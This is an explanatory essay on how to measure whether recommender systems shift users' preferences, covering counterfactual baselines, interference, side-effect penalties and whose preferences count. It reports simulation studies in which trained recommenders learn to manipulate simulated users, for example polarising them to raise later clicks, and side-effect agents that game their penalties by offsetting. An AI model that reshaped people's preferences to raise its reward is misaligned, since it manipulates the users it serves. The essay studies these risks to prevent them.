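# Estimating What a User's Preferences Would Have Been Without a Recommender

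## Why a preference shift needs a comparison that nobody observes

A recommender system, or recommender, is software that selects which items a person sees on a website or app, and in what order. The items may be videos, news articles, songs, products or other people's posts. Most recommenders use records of what the user clicked, saved, skipped or watched to the end, and of what people with similar histories did next. A large platform can hold hundreds of millions of items, so the recommender determines most of what a user ever sees there.

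A recommender may partly determine what a user comes to want. Someone who joined a video site to learn bicycle repair and a year later mostly watches political commentary has changed. To tell whether the site changed them, we would have to compare them with the same person given a different past.

### Policies, slates and training goals

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) describe the exchange between user and recommender as a loop. At each step $t$, the user sees a set of items, called a slate $s_t$, and chooses an item $x_t$ from it. A policy $\pi$ is the rule that determines the next slate from the record of slates and choices so far. Two users with different records get different slates from the same policy, and replacing the policy changes what both of them see next.

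Engineers can train a policy toward different goals. The traditional kind is greedy, or myopic: a model predicts how likely the user is to click each candidate item (or watch it, or save it), and the policy shows the items with the highest predictions. What the user does tomorrow does not enter into it. The alternative is to train for a total over time, often with reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a program tries out actions and adjusts its policy toward those that bring more reward in the long run. Ben Ayed, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *RecoMind*, write the goal as the expected value of

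$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t r_t$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ (a weighted sum of responses such as saves and hides) and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts later rewards. With $\gamma = 0$ only the present response counts, and the policy is greedy again. With $\gamma$ near 1, an item that few people click can still be worth showing if it leads to more clicks afterwards.

"Afterwards" may mean ten minutes or several weeks. RecoMind optimises within a single session. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026), from the image-sharing platform Pinterest, starts with a reward of 1 if the user comes back and is active within a set window, and 0 otherwise. Return visits arrive late and are hard to credit to any one recommendation, so the team trains on earlier signals that stand in for them,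 such as saves and long chains of exploration from one image to related ones. Pinterest now uses these signals on its home feed, search results, related-image pages and notifications. They also work in models without reinforcement learning, so a system with a long-run goal does not necessarily use that method.

### Behaviour, preference, belief and attitude

In an example from *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021), two students, Alice and Bob, join a news platform. The platform shows them the same three articles about student politics, and both click all three. Bob clicks because his friends are in the cover photos, while Alice is interested in politics. The platform's records of the two are identical until an article on federal politics appears, which Alice is more likely to open than Bob.

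The clicks are behaviour. Alice and Bob differ in preference, the unobserved valuation of items that, together with the slate, explains what a person chooses. Beliefs and attitudes are easy to confuse with preferences. If Alice reads that the student union has overspent and takes this to be true, she has formed a belief, a view of how things are. If she also comes to disapprove of the union's president, she has formed an attitude, a favourable or unfavourable evaluation of a person, group or policy. She could form both without wanting to read more or less about student politics than before. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, draw the main distinction by calling preferences conative, meaning that they aim at bringing something about, and beliefs cognitive, meaning that they describe the world. Some writers use the terms more loosely.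 Kasirzadeh and Evans, for example, use "preferences", "opinions", "beliefs" and "interests" interchangeably, so a reader of this literature has to check each time what has supposedly shifted.

Behaviour can also change without a change in preference, because behaviour depends on the slate. If Alice's feed stops carrying politics, she will click on less politics. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a similar effect in a large randomised field experiment. Engagement changed when a platform ran a temporary content-moderation campaign, and the change persisted after the campaign ended. The evidence pointed to the recommender, which had trained on the unusual behaviour of the campaign period and reallocated users' feeds accordingly. Someone who saw only the engagement figures might have concluded that the campaign had changed people's tastes.

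Franklin and colleagues stress that behaviour often comes before a preference and helps to create it, as well as resulting from it. Bob, who clicked for the photographs, may therefore become interested in student politics.

### Why before and after is not enough

A change in a user's preferences between joining and a year later doesn't show how much the recommender influenced them, even if both measurements are perfect. People also change because they graduate, move house, fall ill, make friends or live through elections. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) distinguishes shifts that an algorithm causes from those that would have happened without it. Its example of the latter is a crash-prediction program trained only on summer data and then used when roads are snowy.

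Statisticians handle this with potential outcomes. Let $U_t(1)$ be a user's preferences at time $t$ if the recommender has been choosing her slates, and $U_t(0)$ her preferences at the same time if some stated alternative has been choosing them instead. The induced shift is

$$\Delta_t = U_t(1) - U_t(0).$$

The before-and-after figure is a different quantity. Writing $U_0$ for her preferences at the start,

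$$U_t(1) - U_0 = \Delta_t + \big[U_t(0) - U_0\big],$$

so it adds together the induced shift and whatever change would have come under the alternative. Only when the bracket is zero do the two agree. Take Alice's interest in politics on a scale from 0 to 10, with invented figures:

| Start | After a year with the recommender | After a year with the alternative | Before-and-after change | Induced shift |
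|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 | 7 | +3 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 0 | +2 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | −1 | +1 |

The top row shows a large change that the recommender did not cause. In the middle row, the recommender sustained an interest that would otherwise have faded, but a before-and-after study would report no effect. In the bottom row, such a study would get even the sign of the effect wrong.

Real logs also lack this comparison. Wang and colleagues looked at Pinterest users who had been active on at most one day in each of two successive weeks. About 4% of them were then active on three or more days in each of the following two weeks. Planning a wedding, refitting a kitchen or seeing a run of good recommendations could each have caused this increase, and the log doesn't show what the same users would have done with other recommendations. The team also found that longer sessions precede quicker returns,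 which it calls an observational finding rather than a causal one.

For any one user, at least one of the two terms in $\Delta_t$ is always unobserved. Alice has only one history, so if the recommender chose her slates, her preferences without it, $U_t(0)$, never came about, and no amount of extra data on her will reveal them directly. Her preferences with the recommender, $U_t(1)$, are hidden too, because the platform records only her choices. This makes the problem a little harder than in a drug trial, where doctors can at least measure each patient's blood pressure. We have to infer Alice's preferences from her choices, and also infer what those preferences would have been without the recommender.

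The 0 in $U_t(0)$ stands for an alternative to the recommender, and the researcher has to specify which one. A chronological feed, a feed of randomly chosen items and no platform would each have left Alice with different preferences, so each gives a different $\Delta_t$.

### Three questions that sound alike

The question "How did the recommender change people's preferences?" can mean at least three things, and evidence that is enough to answer it in one sense may be almost useless in another.

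A platform can estimate how much the recommender shifts preferences on average without observing anyone in both conditions. If it randomly assigns users to the recommender or the alternative, the two groups are alike at the outset apart from chance, so the difference between their later averages estimates the average of $\Delta_t$. However, this average can hide individual shifts. If the recommender moves half the users up by 2 and the other half down by 2, the average shift is zero even though the recommender affected every user.

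The comparison can be about how current users' preferences would develop if the platform changed its policy today. Carroll and colleagues treat this as forecasting. They use a user's record under the old policy to estimate her present state, then predict how her preferences would develop under the new one. An engineer would want this forecast before launching a new policy. But current users have already spent months or years with the old policy, and Carroll and colleagues point out that these users' preferences may already have become extreme, so a forecast that starts today will miss some of the damage. Even if little changes when the recommender is turned off, it may have changed preferences a great deal earlier.

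The question can also be about one person's past. What would Alice prefer now if her slates had come from something else since her first day? This is the individual counterfactual, which most people have in mind when they ask what an app has done to them. An experiment's average is not enough to answer it, because it concerns Alice in particular. One would have to use her actual record to infer what she was like when she joined, and then work out how that person would have changed over a year with different slates, which Carroll and colleagues have proposed doing by simulation. Sharma, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *A Unified Causal Framework for Auditing Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns*, distinguish interventional from counterfactual questions by what one holds fixed. An interventional question is about what would happen across the population if the recommendations were changed.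 A counterfactual question is about what such a change would have done to a particular user, given everything that in fact happened to that user. They judge the quantities involved to be "hard (if not impossible) to obtain in practice".

### Where the concern came from

The current worry took shape in a handful of papers between 2019 and 2022, and much of it rests on how recommenders are scored. Krueger and colleagues imagined engineers who judge a recommender by how accurately it predicts clicks. Accuracy can rise because the predictions get better or because the users get easier to predict, and the score does not distinguish the two. In this argument, an "incentive" is just a behaviour that would raise the score. Myopic training can keep such an incentive hidden, because the gain in score comes later than anything the training takes into account. But when Krueger and colleagues added an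 outer round of selection to a toy news environment, repeatedly copying the best-scoring of 20 recommenders over the worst, users' interests drifted faster and further. Kasirzadeh and Evans extended the argument to reinforcement learning, where later rewards count by design. Their program chose 30 articles in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, for simulated users who became keener on their own side whenever they saw the other. For left-leaning users, it learned to test the user's leanings first and then show mainly right-wing articles, which drew few clicks but raised the clicks that left-wing articles would draw later. The centrist user was the only one it did not treat this way. Carroll and colleagues made the general case that some preferences are easier to satisfy because more content exists for them, and that strong tastes bring more engagement than weak ones.

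A recommender with a short horizon can still shift a user's preferences. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) models a user whose interest in an item rises a little with each click and falls a little each time she sees it without clicking. Under mild conditions, her interests become extreme. A recommender with exact information about her current interests, which always showed her the five items she liked best, sped this up without planning to change her interests. They drifted more slowly under less accurate recommenders that used some slates for exploration, and most slowly under random slates. Because they still drifted under random slates, even the alternative $U_t(0)$ changes over time in this model. In a later simulation by Carroll and colleagues, the long-horizon policy shifted users' preferences the most, and the myopic policy shifted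 them in the same direction but less.

In each of these simulations, the modellers specified the rule by which items change preferences, as Krueger and colleagues say explicitly of theirs. The results are good evidence that training can exploit such a rule where one exists, but they don't show how strongly it operates in people. Carroll and colleagues acknowledged in 2022 that the degree of undesirable influence in practice "has yet to be measured".

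Since then, platforms have mostly measured engagement. In a live test on a video service, Ben Ayed and colleagues found that their long-horizon policy raised the number of videos watched for more than ten seconds by 15.81%. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform, gave a fifth of its users a policy trained for lasting ties between viewers and creators, and *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) reports gains of 0.131% in average watch time and 0.021% in weekly retention. So platforms are moving to longer horizons and gaining engagement, though sometimes very little. But these figures are subject to the scoring problem, because a rise in watch time looks the same whether the policy found better videos for people as they were or changed them into people who watch more.

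Other field experiments have the same limit. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems on users* (2024) describes one at the furniture retailer Wayfair, where 95% of customers saw the recommender and 5% saw popular items instead. The recommender led to more searches, more clicks and a higher chance of purchase, all of which are behaviour. A 2023 experiment on X came closer to measuring preferences. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) found that switching on the algorithmic feed moved users' political opinions, but these are attitudes to policy, not valuations of the items in a feed.

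## Choosing what "without a recommender" means

Without a recommender, people might read a chronological feed, search for what they want, or leave the platform. A researcher can find that the recommender strengthened a taste when compared with one of these alternatives but weakened it when compared with another.

### Four baselines for one user

In an invented example, a researcher shows a user a fixed test slate when she signs up and again a year later. One item on it is an outrage clip, a video meant to make viewers angry at some person or group. Because the slate stays the same, a difference in her choices has to come from a change in her. Her chance of picking the outrage clip is 0.20 at sign-up and 0.45 after a year with the recommender. Suppose we also knew, as nobody could in practice, what the chance would have been if she had spent the year in each of four other ways.

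| Comparison condition | Chance after a year | Change since sign-up | Induced shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random slates | 0.30 | +0.10 | 0.45 − 0.30 = +0.15 |
| Chronological feed | 0.38 | +0.18 | 0.45 − 0.38 = +0.07 |
| Popularity ranking | 0.48 | +0.28 | 0.45 − 0.48 = −0.03 |
| No platform | 0.22 | +0.02 | 0.45 − 0.22 = +0.23 |

In every row the last two columns add up to 0.25, which is her before-and-after change with the recommender. The rows differ in how much of that change would have happened without the recommender. The recommender accounts for nearly all of it compared with no platform, and a little over a quarter compared with a chronological feed. It left her slightly less drawn to outrage than a popularity ranking would have, perhaps because the most popular clips on this invented site are angrier than the ones the recommender chose for her. A critic could quote +0.23 and the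 company −0.03, and both figures would be correct for the baselines they used.

The baseline matters less if we only want to compare two recommenders. If a second policy would have brought her to 0.36, it is 0.09 below the first whichever baseline we subtract from both. But the baseline matters again if we score policies by their distance from it, as a designer might do to penalise influence of any kind. The second policy is 0.02 away from the chronological feed's 0.38 and the first is 0.07 away, so the second looks safer. If we use the popularity ranking's 0.48 as the baseline instead, the distances become 0.12 and 0.03, and the first looks safer.

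### What each condition removes and leaves in place

| Comparison condition | Removes | Leaves in place | Closest real data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random slates | Any response to the user's record | The catalogue and the slate format | A small test group, for as long as its members stay |
| A user who sees the whole catalogue | All selection of items | The catalogue | None |
| Chronological feed | Ranking by predicted response | The accounts she follows and how often they post | A randomly chosen group kept on a chronological feed |
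| Popularity ranking | Personalisation | Other users' past clicks | A test group that sees popular items |
| Search and subscriptions only | Items she did not ask for | Past subscriptions and the ranking of search results | A test group with recommendations switched off |
| Earlier version of the algorithm | The latest changes | Everything older | The old-version group in an ordinary product test |
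| No platform for this user | Everything she did there | Her friends' use, and other platforms | People paid to deactivate their accounts |
| No recommender for anybody | Its effects on users, creators and their dealings with each other | The platform, and whatever then orders its items | Whole communities switching off together, at best |

Carroll and colleagues take as their ideal an "omniscient" user who can see and take in the whole catalogue and choose freely, so that nobody else's selection influences how her preferences develop. No platform will ever have data on such a user, so they substitute random slates, which at least are not chosen in response to a user's past behavior. They call the preference changes under random slates "natural preference shifts" and estimate them by simulation. In their simulated environment, these shifts went in the opposite direction from those the trained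 policies induced.

Random slates may be a long way from the ideal they stand in for, though. If one video in 10,000 is about bicycle repair and a user sees 100 random videos a day, she will see a repair video about once every 100 days, while the omniscient user could watch one every evening. A narrow interest that would thrive under the ideal might well die out under random slates. Many people would also probably give up on a random feed within days, and anyone who stuck with it for a year would be unusual.

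A "random" recommender also needs a sampling rule. If the platform draws from all items with equal probability, creators who upload in bulk take up most of the slates. If it draws a topic at random and then an item within it, a niche topic like beekeeping appears as often as football. Neither rule keeps preferences fixed. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) tested a completely random recommender in Krueger and colleagues' toy news environment, and preferences still drifted a little, as they did in Jiang and colleagues' model.

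A bigger difficulty is that both conditions keep the existing catalogue. Creators make what gets them an audience, and on a large platform the recommender largely determines who gets one. If it has favoured outrage clips for years, creators may have made enough of them to raise the clips' share of the catalogue from, say, 5% to 20%. A random slate of 20 items would then contain four on average instead of one. Part of the 0.30 in the example could therefore come from the recommender's effect on the catalogue, in which case subtracting 0.30 from 0.45 would understate the recommender's influence.

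*The Myth of the Algorithm*, a Knight First Amendment Institute essay on how platforms amplify content, makes the general objection that a baseline that depends on the present state of any part of the system assumes away the past bias and amplification that shaped it. The essay therefore looks for measures that need no neutral baseline. It is about the reach of posts, but the objection applies equally to tastes.

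A chronological feed, which shows posts from followed accounts newest first, has the best data of any condition here. When Twitter introduced its algorithmic timeline in 2016, it kept 1% of users on the chronological one. Tech Policy Press' *What Will Amplification Mean in Court* describes how researchers later used this group to define an amplification ratio, the reach of a set of tweets in the algorithmic group divided by their reach in the chronological group. The ratio has a clear meaning because people actually used the chronological feed.

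A chronological feed depends heavily on whom a user follows, and the recommender may have suggested many of those accounts. A user who switches to it after a year keeps those accounts. Starting her on it from her first day avoids this problem, but everyone else still uses the algorithmic feed, and the people she follows share what they find there. A chronological feed also gives more space to accounts that post often. If she follows 50 accounts that post once a day and five that post 30 times a day, the five produce 150 of the 200 posts in her feed, or 75%. If the frequent posters are also the angry ones, a chronological feed can increase her taste for outrage even though it doesn't predict what she will click.

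A popularity ranking is easy to build and test, and Wayfair has tested one. It shows everyone the same list, which removes personalisation. But the clicks it counts came mostly from slates the recommender chose, so the list is something like the recommender's past output averaged over all users. Items near the top also collect more clicks, which helps keep them there. By most definitions a popularity ranking is a recommender too, so a shift measured against it is best read as the effect of personalisation.

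One could instead show the user only what she asks for. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* distinguishes three models of how posts spread: by subscription, through the network of users who pass them on, and by algorithm. Real platforms mix all three, so switching off recommendations leaves a combination of the other two that may never have run by itself. If friends can still pass posts on, she will see many that she never asked for. Search results can also depend on the recommender. Pinterest, for example, uses the same long-run signals in search as in its home feed. Because the user has to know what to type, this condition also favours interests she already has over ones she might have stumbled on.

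An earlier version of the algorithm is the easiest comparison for platforms to make, because they already test new versions against old ones. This comparison measures only the effect of the latest changes. If the old version would have brought the user in the example to 0.43, the shift from the update is only +0.02, which excludes any effect the old version had on her. An algorithm from five years ago is also hard to revive, because its original training data doesn't cover today's items, and retraining it on today's data would use behaviour that its successors helped to produce.

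For the user in the example, leaving the platform gives the largest shift, +0.23, but it removes much more than the recommender. She also loses her friends' posts and her messages, and she will spend the time on something else, possibly another platform with its own recommender. So the +0.23 is the effect of the whole platform, relative to whatever she would have done instead.

### One user leaves, or everyone does

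When one person stops using a recommender, the people around her still talk about what it showed them, and creators still make clips for it. Both may affect her tastes while she is away. Statisticians call this interference, meaning that one person's outcome depends on what other people were shown.

To keep the two cases apart, let $U(x, X)$ be a user's preferences when $x$ is 1 if she uses the recommender and 0 if she does not, and $X$ is the share of other people who use it. Then

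$$U(1,X) - U(0,0) = \big[U(1,X) - U(0,X)\big] + \big[U(0,X) - U(0,0)\big].$$

The left side compares the present world with one in which nobody has the recommender. The first bracket is the effect of the user's own use while other people keep using the recommender, which an experiment on a few scattered users can estimate. The second is the effect of other people's use on someone who abstains, which such an experiment does not measure.

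The formula adapts one that Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues used in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2024) to measure the value people get from TikTok and Instagram. In the summer of 2023, they recruited students from 365 US universities and asked them to choose repeatedly between keeping an account and deactivating it for four weeks in return for varying sums. To make the stakes real, a computer would generate an offer, and a student picked for the study would be paid that amount to deactivate only if her answers showed that she would accept it.

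The team asked users to value deactivating their accounts under three conditions. If everyone else stayed, users wanted $55 on average to give up TikTok and $47 to give up Instagram. If all other participating students at their university had also been offered money to deactivate, the averages fell to $39 and $37, since an account is worth less when fewer people are there. If all participating students, themselves included, would deactivate together, users were willing to pay for it, $24 on average for TikTok and $6 for Instagram. The platform's existence had negative value for 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users, and many of them would still have wanted money to leave alone. They were in the collective trap of using a product because others do while wishing that it did not exist.

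Non-users provide the most direct evidence on the second bracket. A later policy brief, *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026), reports that 83% of TikTok non-users and 56% of Instagram non-users would pay something for a joint shutdown. Including non-users raises the average payment to $43 for TikTok and $9 for Instagram. The TikTok result is firmer because the sample had 336 TikTok non-users and only 25 Instagram non-users.

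A general dislike of technology companies might have produced the same reversal, so the team also ran the experiment on navigation apps such as Google Maps. Users still placed a positive value on these apps, even under a joint shutdown. A more serious worry is that the sample leans towards people who are unhappy with Instagram. Only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to join the deactivation study, and 57% of the Instagram users who agreed preferred a world without Instagram, compared with 39% of those who declined. The joint shutdown was also rather unlikely, because it required the team to recruit two thirds of the students at a university, and the company that supplied the participants had signed up about 7% of undergraduates at the colleges in the sample. Participants nonetheless put the chance of the Instagram shutdown at about 45%, and those who thought it more likely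 placed an even lower value on the platform.

These figures are prices for a whole platform, including its messages and group chats, so they don't measure changes in taste or isolate the recommender. But they do show that two meanings of "without it" can give values with opposite signs for the same people, app and four-week period. Whether tastes behave like this is an open question, but there are obvious ways other people's use could affect one person's tastes. A student who has quit TikTok still hears about the clips at lunch. Someone who stays on a platform but resets her own history still gets recommendations from a model trained on everyone else's. Akpinar, Liu and colleagues propose a measure of this last dependence in *Counterfactual Metrics for Auditing Black-Box Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns*. With one user's record held fixed, it measures how far her recommendations can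 move when the data of a limited number of other users is altered.

Testing "no recommender for anybody" would require switching off the recommender for whole communities at once. Even a whole campus might not be enough, because creators work for a national or worldwide audience and would hardly notice the change. The platform would also still have to order its items somehow, so the researcher must choose a chronological feed or some other rule for everyone, and that rule would in time shape the catalogue too.

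### Baselines in research on side effects

Researchers who train AI agents (programs that act in an environment to reach a goal) ran into a similar choice. They wanted an agent to do its task without needless damage, such as breaking a vase on its way across a room. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the agent's reward at every step:

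$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \cdot d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1})$$

Here $r$ is the reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$ of the environment, $s'_{t+1}$ is a baseline state, $d$ measures how far the actual next state departs from the baseline, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. (In these formulas $s$ stands for a state, not a slate.) The penalty depends on the choice of baseline, and Krakovna and colleagues compared three candidates in small grid worlds.

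One possible baseline is the starting state, which for preferences means the user's tastes at sign-up. With this baseline, the recommender is penalized even when the user changes for reasons of her own. If an election makes Alice curious about federal politics, the penalty gives the recommender an incentive to keep politics away from her. A similar problem appeared in a simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer while an agent walks to a goal. The agent could reach the goal just as fast without touching the dish, but under two of the three penalties tested with this baseline, it took the dish off the belt because the customer's eating would have changed the starting state irreversibly. Carroll and colleagues tried initial preferences as one of their baselines, but called it very crude and warned against a system that actively tries to keep preferences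 static.

The inaction baseline is the state that would have come about if the agent had done nothing since the start. With this baseline, the agent has no reason to stop the customer from eating, because he would have eaten anyway. In a second grid world, a vase is moving towards the end of a belt, where it will break, and the agent gets a reward for lifting it off. With some of the penalties, the agent lifted the vase off, collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, because the vase breaks in the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting. A recommender might similarly help someone who joined to learn Spanish, see her come to love Spanish films, and then steer her away from them because she would never have found them without it.

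Offsetting is sometimes desirable. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) discusses an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. The agent should close the door behind it, because otherwise the wind may knock over a vase. Similarly, a recommender that has drawn a user into outrage clips while exploring her tastes should lead her out again. The inaction baseline treats the Spanish films and the outrage clips alike, so a designer who wants to distinguish them has to judge which change was worth keeping.

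Inaction is also hard to define for a recommender. Lindner and colleagues note that an agent that was never deployed differs from one that is present and does nothing, because its mere presence can affect the environment. They add that doing nothing can be disastrous, as when the agent is driving on a motorway. A feed that does nothing is a blank page, which amounts to no platform. If the recommender had never existed, the catalogue and the user's subscriptions would be different too.

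The third candidate, stepwise inaction, compares the actual state with the one that would have followed if the agent had skipped only its *last* action. The agent then incurs one penalty for each change, when it happens, and gains nothing by undoing it later. In the vase world, this removed the offsetting. For preferences, it means comparing today's slate with, say, a random slate shown today to the user as she now is. In the example, her chance of picking outrage rose by 0.25 over 365 days, or about 0.0007 a day. Each day's comparison starts from the tastes she has by then, so none of them measures the accumulated change. The method also misses the effect of a clip that changes nothing visible today but starts an interest that grows over months. Krakovna and colleagues deal with delayed effects by running both branches forward in a model and comparing the futures, which for a user would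 require a model of how her tastes develop. Stepwise inaction also gives the recommender no reason to undo a shift it has already caused.

Another of their examples shows how a penalty can miss damage when the default is bad. If an agent is driving on a winding road, doing nothing always ends in a crash, which would spill any coffee in the car anyway, so the penalty does not count coffee the agent spills. Likewise, if random slates would make people angrier, a penalty measured from random slates does not count the same increase in anger when a recommender causes it.

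Farquhar and colleagues applied this line of work to recommenders, and in their simulation the choice of baseline hardly mattered. They score a policy by the clicks it would get if users' preferences had developed as in the baseline, so the policy gains nothing by changing users' actual preferences. They tried three baselines, which were simulating a random policy, having each user's favourite topic gain a little at every step, and freezing preferences at their starting values. All three slowed the drift by similar amounts, with the random policy slowing it slightly more. This is consistent with the outrage example. Removing the incentive only requires that the baseline preferences not depend on what the recommender does, and even a fairly inaccurate guess can meet that requirement. Measuring a shift requires a more accurate baseline, because any error in the baseline becomes an error in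 the measurement.

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) leaves the choice of a baseline to later work and notes that the right one is often not obvious. A baseline here is what happens by default, and it is used to filter out whatever the agent did not cause. It doesn't have to be safe or good, so the popularity ranking in the outrage example would qualify, even though the user would have picked the outrage clip almost half the time under it.

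## Deciding which preferences count as the user's own

A baseline lets us measure how far a recommender moved someone's preferences, but not whether the change was bad for him. Suppose a man joins a video site to learn the guitar, and a year later he spends his evenings watching live chess. With a chronological feed, he would still be playing the guitar and would have no interest in chess. The induced shift is large, but we can't tell from its size whether he lost a hobby he loved or found one he likes better.

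To get from the shift to a verdict we need a standard, and the argument that somebody has to choose one is short:

1. A shift in someone's preferences is good or bad only by some standard.
2. The usual standard is the person's own preferences.
3. His preferences at sign-up, his preferences now and the preferences he would have had under each alternative can disagree about the shift.
4. So there is no verdict until somebody decides which of them to use.

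We call the preferences with this authority reference preferences, and they can differ from the baseline. For example, a researcher could measure the guitarist's shift using a chronological feed as the baseline, but judge that shift by what he wanted when he signed up.

Premise 2 is the easiest to reject. Few people think that well-being consists in satisfying just any preference, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, though a number of authors defend refined versions of the idea. A researcher could instead hold that lost sleep or false beliefs are bad for people whatever they want. But the researcher would still have to choose a standard, and would be telling the guitarist what is good for him.

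Under Premise 3, the preferences can disagree, but they don't always. Suppose a user wanted nothing to do with gambling videos when he signed up and would have avoided them under any other feed, but now watches them every night and hates it. The shift goes against his original preferences, his current ones, and those he would have had under another feed, so nobody has to choose between them. But effective influence tends to remove this agreement, because a person whose tastes have really changed usually likes the result.

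### Before, after, without and on reflection

Preferences at sign-up have an obvious claim to be the user's own, since the recommender had not yet influenced them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives an example that shows the appeal of earlier preferences. A woman with health problems asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. She gave the first instruction because she foresaw this request, so an assistant that always obeys the latest request makes that instruction useless.

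The same rule forbids growth. Someone who joins a platform at 14 and leaves at 24 will have changed in ways her younger self would have found boring or embarrassing. By her younger self's standard, much of her education counts as damage. In another of the paper's examples, a therapy chatbot learns what a man values while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. If the chatbot then treats those values as fixed, it will encourage the patterns, even if he would soon have questioned them.

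An obvious repair is to ask what the user would want *now* if the recommender had never chosen for them. These undisturbed preferences can still mature over time. Both Farquhar and colleagues and Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) judged their policies by something like them. This standard works best when the user would have been fine without the recommender, and badly when they would not. For example, a girl in a closed religious community might happen to see people in her feed who left and are living well. Without the feed she would have stayed and wanted nothing else, so the change in her is bad by the standard of her undisturbed preferences, but it is hard to see why those preferences should settle the matter. People also go to tutors and therapists to become different from what they would otherwise have been, and this standard gives no credit for that. It also has no single answer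 for each user, since each comparison condition yields its own set of undisturbed preferences.

Relying on present preferences avoids this speculation. The guitarist now likes chess, and anyone who overrules that preference does so on behalf of a past or hypothetical version of him. Thaler and Sunstein gave defenders of "nudges" (small changes to how choices are presented) a similar principle, that an intervention should leave people better off "as judged by themselves". L. A. Paul and Sunstein later pointed out that this test may give no single answer when the intervention changes the preferences people judge by. The guitarist is glad he came to love chess, but if he had kept up the guitar, he would have been glad of that instead.

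Successful manipulation is the hardest case for relying on a user's present preferences. If a feed turns someone into a devoted believer in a conspiracy theory, he will be grateful to the platform for showing him what he now takes to be the truth, and more thorough manipulation will make him more grateful.

The remaining option is to count what the user would endorse on reflection, with good information, enough time and no pressure from others. This standard is attractive because it can be used to overrule both the conspiracy believer and the 14-year-old, but nobody can observe what a user would endorse under those conditions. Carroll and colleagues point out that Roderick Firth's version of the ideal requires an observer who knows and perceives everything, and no user we survey will ever be in that state. Franklin and colleagues add that people also have preferences about the conditions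 for good reflection. Some feel most truly themselves in emotional moments and would not accept a verdict reached in calm ones. The conclusions may also depend on the preferences the user has when he starts reflecting. If we gave the guitarist a month to think it over at sign-up and another month now, he might well reach different conclusions and consider both well thought out.

Another option is to give every version of the person a say. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Richard Pettigrew argues that someone making a decision should use a weighted combination of the values of her past, present and future selves. This is sensible advice for a person, but it is harder to apply to a recommender, which helps determine who the future selves are. Giving future selves a lot of weight lets a policy raise its score by producing selves that are easy to please, while giving them little weight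 brings us close to using only initial or present preferences.

### When no policy suits every version of the user

Carroll and colleagues made the problem precise in their 2024 paper. In ordinary reinforcement learning, there is a single reward function $R(s,a,s')$, which scores the action $a$ that takes the world from state $s$ to state $s'$. They replace it with a family of functions $R_\theta$, one for each cognitive state $\theta$ that the person could be in. A rule

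$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

gives the probabilities of what happens to the world and to the person after each action. The person's reward function can therefore change, and the system's actions can change it. A cognitive state covers more than preferences, because it includes anything that affects how the person would evaluate an action, such as beliefs and moods.

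Each action now has several scores, including scores from states the person is not in. A man who dislikes conspiracy videos can say how he would want a feed to treat him if he ever became a believer. A policy is optimal with respect to $\theta$ if it has the highest expected total when $R_\theta$ scores every step, whatever state the person is actually in. A setting is *normatively ambiguous* if no policy is optimal with respect to all the reachable states at once. Write $EU_\theta(\pi)$ for the expected total of policy $\pi$ when $R_\theta$ scores every step, and $\Theta$ for the set of reachable cognitive states. The setting is then ambiguous if there is no $\pi$ such that

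$$EU_\theta(\pi) \ge EU_\theta(\pi') \quad \text{for every policy } \pi' \text{ and every } \theta \in \Theta.$$

The main example has one user with two possible cognitive states and a system with two possible actions. At each step, the system either shows him conspiracy content, which makes or keeps him a believer, or does nothing, and he returns to or stays in his natural state.

| Who scores the step | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy content |
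|---|---|---|
| The user in his natural state | 10 | −100 |
| The user as a believer | −100 | 100 |

In his natural state, the user wants the system never to show him such content, even if he becomes a believer. Once he is a believer, he wants the system always to show it, even if he recovers. No policy can satisfy both preferences, so the setting is normatively ambiguous.

Suppose we let him score each step as he is at that moment, which is roughly what a recommender does when it maximises total clicks. The first conspiracy video costs 100, because he is still in his natural state. After that he is a believer and each further video earns 100. Over $H$ steps the total is

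$$-100 + 100(H-1) = 100H - 200,$$

while leaving him alone earns $10H$. With two steps, leaving him alone wins by 20 to 0. With three, converting him wins by 100 to 30, and the gap keeps growing. He objects to the conversion at the only moment when he is able to, and later satisfaction outweighs the objection.

One could reply that if the man minds converting that much, his first score should have been −10,000. But if he may change his score to block the conversion, the believer may change his own to ensure it, and each could keep responding to the other without end. The sum also assumes that 100 points from the believer are worth as much as 100 from the man before he converted. Philosophers and economists dispute whether we can compare satisfaction across stages of a life this way.

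The paper compares eight objectives, which differ in who does the scoring and in what the policy may do.

| Objective | Who scores each step | Main failure |
|---|---|---|
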